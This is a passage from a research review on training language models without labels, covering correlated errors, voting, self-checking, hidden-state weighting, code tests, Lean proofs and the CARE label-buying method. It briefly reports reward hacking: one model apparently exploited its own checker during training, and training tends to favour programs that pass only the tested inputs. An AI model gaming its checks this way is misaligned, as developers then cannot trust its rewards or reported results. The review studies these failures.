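independent ones. The same formula applies to averages of estimates. With a correlation of 0.6, 15 models count as about 1.6 independent ones, and no number of models can count as more than 1.67.

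Multiple-choice questions show a similar pattern. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

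A second model can still be a useful check. Suppose it fails on half the questions the first model gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong option in 87% of those cases. It will then repeat about 43% of the first model's errors and give a different answer on the other 57%. Sampling the first model again would expose far fewer errors if that model usually repeats its mistakes.

The choice of models probably matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincided more often between models that shared a developer or base architecture. They also coincided more often between accurate models, so this check may become weaker as models improve. However, the study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, points out that a family with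 nearly identical errors provides only about one independent vote, however many members it has. It proposes voting within each family and then between families. This prevents a large family from outvoting the rest, but it helps only if the families are usually right.

Shared errors also limit what larger committees can achieve. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 models. In their mathematical model, shared errors leave a minimum error rate that additional voters can't remove. When they included the measured correlations, their predictions explained 97% of the variation in how committees performed on other questions, up from 84%.

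The way a training program combines votes can make the problem worse. RLCCF (He et al.) pools answers from several models and gives more weight to a model whose own samples agree. If one model always makes the same mistake while the others' answers vary between the right one and various wrong ones, this weighting favours the mistake.

### Can a model check its own answer?

Sampling a model again repeats the task it may have failed at, but checking a finished answer can be a different and much easier task. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 26 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but confirming that 3 × 7 + 5 works takes only arithmetic.

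They trained two base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 of these puzzles and tested them on 1,000 others. Each model wrote an expression, then received a separate instruction to check it and answer True or False. Other runs used a confidence reward or the true result, which a short program calculated.

In the self-checking runs, the model's own verdicts seem to have supplied the reward, while this program only measured progress. He and colleagues call the model's verdict the proxy reward used in training, and they report how often it matched the program's result. If the program had supplied the reward, the two would always have matched. One sentence in their description could suggest that the program supplied the reward in every run, but the rest of the paper indicates otherwise.

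Both models ended with higher accuracy than under the confidence reward. The accuracy of the verdicts fell around update 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the model trying to exploit its own checker. Verdict accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of correct expressions kept rising.

The recovery doesn't by itself show that the checking improved, because a checker that always answered True would also become more accurate as the model got better at the puzzle. But such a checker would give every expression the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from it. The model's continued improvement therefore suggests that the verdicts still separated some right expressions from wrong ones. A comparison with random verdicts would have made this more certain, since random rewards can improve some Qwen models.

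Success also depended on the wording of the instruction. The smaller base model improved with only one of two versions, the one that told it to judge the given expression without looking for a new one and to reject anything that wasn't valid arithmetic. The instruction-tuned model of the same size improved with both, from above 60% to above 80%. Without an answer key or a program to evaluate the expressions, a developer would have had trouble telling which instruction worked.

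Self-checking can catch a failed search if the model's arithmetic is sound, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake that affects both the search and the check, such as a false belief about what 7 × 8 equals. In Lu and colleagues' example of the divisors of 284, the model checked its work and confirmed an incomplete list. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* notes that shared errors also matter when one model grades another. A grader that makes the same mistakes as the model it grades will tend to approve them, and a model that grades itself is the extreme case.

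He et al. classify self-checking as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers, and argue that such checks do not get worse as a model changes. That is true of the program that evaluates Countdown expressions, but not necessarily of the model's verdicts, because training changes the parameters that produce them. He et al. also cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model that learned from self-checking, but note that it implemented the idea differently, so its success supports the general approach more than this particular method.

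Checking may help less when it isn't much easier than answering. On four sets of competition problems, Lin and colleagues compared majority voting with CoVerRL, which trains an answer generator and a verifier together. CoVerRL's average accuracy was 3.5 points higher for a Llama model, but only 1.0 and 0.4 points higher for two stronger Qwen models.

### Evidence inside the model

Two sets of solutions can have the same final answers even if the model reached them in different ways. *SpeCal* tries to use this difference by analyzing hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each token. It averages the hidden states across the tokens in each of eight solutions, so each solution becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

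The method then adjusts how strongly each problem and solution affects training. A problem counts for more if its eight points are well spread out along a moderate number of directions. To weight a solution, the program removes it from the group, so that it can't serve as evidence for itself, and finds the main directions in which the other seven vary. The solution counts for more if its difference from their average lies mostly along those directions.

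This check can detect a solution that is unlike the others, or a group with too little or too much variety. But all eight solutions come from the same parameters, so if the model makes the same mistake in every one, each will get strong support from the rest. The weights are also never negative, so they can weaken an update that favours a wrong answer but can't reverse it.

Even so, accuracy improved. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 45.6% on six mathematics tests, compared with 42.7% after ordinary majority voting and 46.7% after training with correct answers. For a Llama model, the figures were 50.3%, 47.9% and 51.1%. With self-certainty as the reward, the adjustment raised Qwen's average on three general reasoning tests from 47.5% to 58.6%.

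These gains show that hidden states can help set how much a program learns from each solution. They don't show that the weights detect wrong answers, and the mathematical analysis in *SpeCal* explicitly does not equate the geometry of hidden states with correctness. A more direct test would compare the weights of right and wrong solutions, especially on problems where the vote is wrong.

### Running code and checking proofs

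A program can sometimes check an answer without using the model's judgement. He et al. give the example of integration. Finding a formula for an integral can be very hard, but a program can test a proposed formula by calculating its value at several points. In Absolute Zero, another method they describe, a model writes programming tasks, and running the code gives the correct results. If the model is wrong about what a piece of code does, running it will usually show the mistake, however confident the model was.

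Tests can still miss errors on inputs they don't include. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has a 90% chance of passing ten random tests, and about a 5% chance of passing 300. Training also favours any program that passes, including one that works only on the tested inputs. The computer that runs the tests is as reliable as before, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones the tests can't detect.

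It also matters who writes the tests. Suppose someone asks for a list of people sorted by surname, and the model misinterprets this as a request to sort by first name. If the model writes both the program and the tests, a program that sorts by first name will pass. The tests are independent evidence about whether the program matches the model's interpretation, but not about whether that interpretation is correct.

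Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter. They accept a proof, written in a formal language, only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. They will almost certainly reject an invalid step, even if the model that wrote it is sure it is valid, so they are about as independent as a check on reasoning can be.

Lean certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and someone still has to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so a model can prove that 2 − 3 = 0. The proof is valid, but it would mislead a reader who had ordinary subtraction in mind. If a formal statement accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, a model can prove any conclusion from them, and Lean will accept the proof because the reasoning is valid.

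Lean can check a proof, but not whether the formal statement matches the original question. This matters when a program translates problems into formal language. He and colleagues report that AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, trained on millions of such translations. A mistranslation does limited harm when the aim is to practise proving things, because a valid proof of an unintended statement is still a valid proof. It matters much more to a person who wants the original question answered. They need to compare the statement with the question themselves.

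### Buying a few correct answers

Many questions have no program that can check their answers, but a developer may be able to pay experts to answer some of them. Comparing the model's answers with a correct one reveals a mistake even if the model makes it in every sample. Each expert answer directly checks only one problem, so the developer has to choose which answers to buy.

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested a method called CARE with enough labels for 20% of the problems in each update. They trained on 17,398 mathematics problems, so this came to about 3,500 labels in each of two passes. To decide which labels are most valuable, they compare the advantages that the eight solutions to a problem would get from the correct answer, $A$, with those they get from the majority vote, $\tilde{A}$:

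$$s=\lVert A-\tilde{A}\rVert_2$$

If the vote is right, the two are identical and $s$ is zero. If five solutions give 40 and three give the correct 36, $s$ is about 5.66, the largest possible value for eight solutions. If five give 40 and none of the eight is right, $s$ is about 2.83, because scoring against the correct answer gives every solution an advantage of zero. Labels are therefore most valuable for problems that the model sometimes solves but where a wrong answer wins the vote.

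CARE has to predict $s$ because calculating it requires the correct answer. A small neural network uses the model's hidden states, the lengths of its solutions and the spread of its answers to estimate whether a vote is right. CARE trains on the votes that seem most reliable, which cover 10% of the problems for the smallest model and 25% for the larger ones. Another network predicts $s$ for the remaining problems, and CARE buys labels for those with the highest predictions. It discards the others, which are more than half of all the problems. CARE also uses the purchased labels to train both networks.

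The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% random labels, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% labels with CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

With a fifth of the labels, CARE achieved 85% to 95% of the improvement from full labelling. It closed 71%, 55% and 88% of the gap between majority voting, which needs no labels, and full labelling for the three models.

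Labelling randomly chosen problems barely helped when the program also trained on votes for all the other problems. Training only on the labelled problems worked better, even when they were chosen at random. Much of CARE's advantage may therefore come from discarding doubtful votes, which fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that hiding wrong votes prevented collapse. Wang and colleagues also aim for the best checkpoint of each run, and finding it requires correct answers beyond the 20% budget.

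CARE can also miss errors, because it requests labels only for problems whose votes look unreliable. If a wrong vote looks reliable, CARE trains on it without requesting the correct answer, and the network that misjudged the vote gets no correction. Such votes may be the confident, repeated mistakes that make an outside check necessary.

A developer could address this by using some of the budget to check a random sample of the votes that CARE trusts. If all 100 votes in a sample were right, the error rate among the trusted votes would probably be below 3%, since a higher rate would produce a perfect sample less than 5% of the time. The developer would need to repeat the test during training, because both the model and the votes that CARE trusts keep changing.
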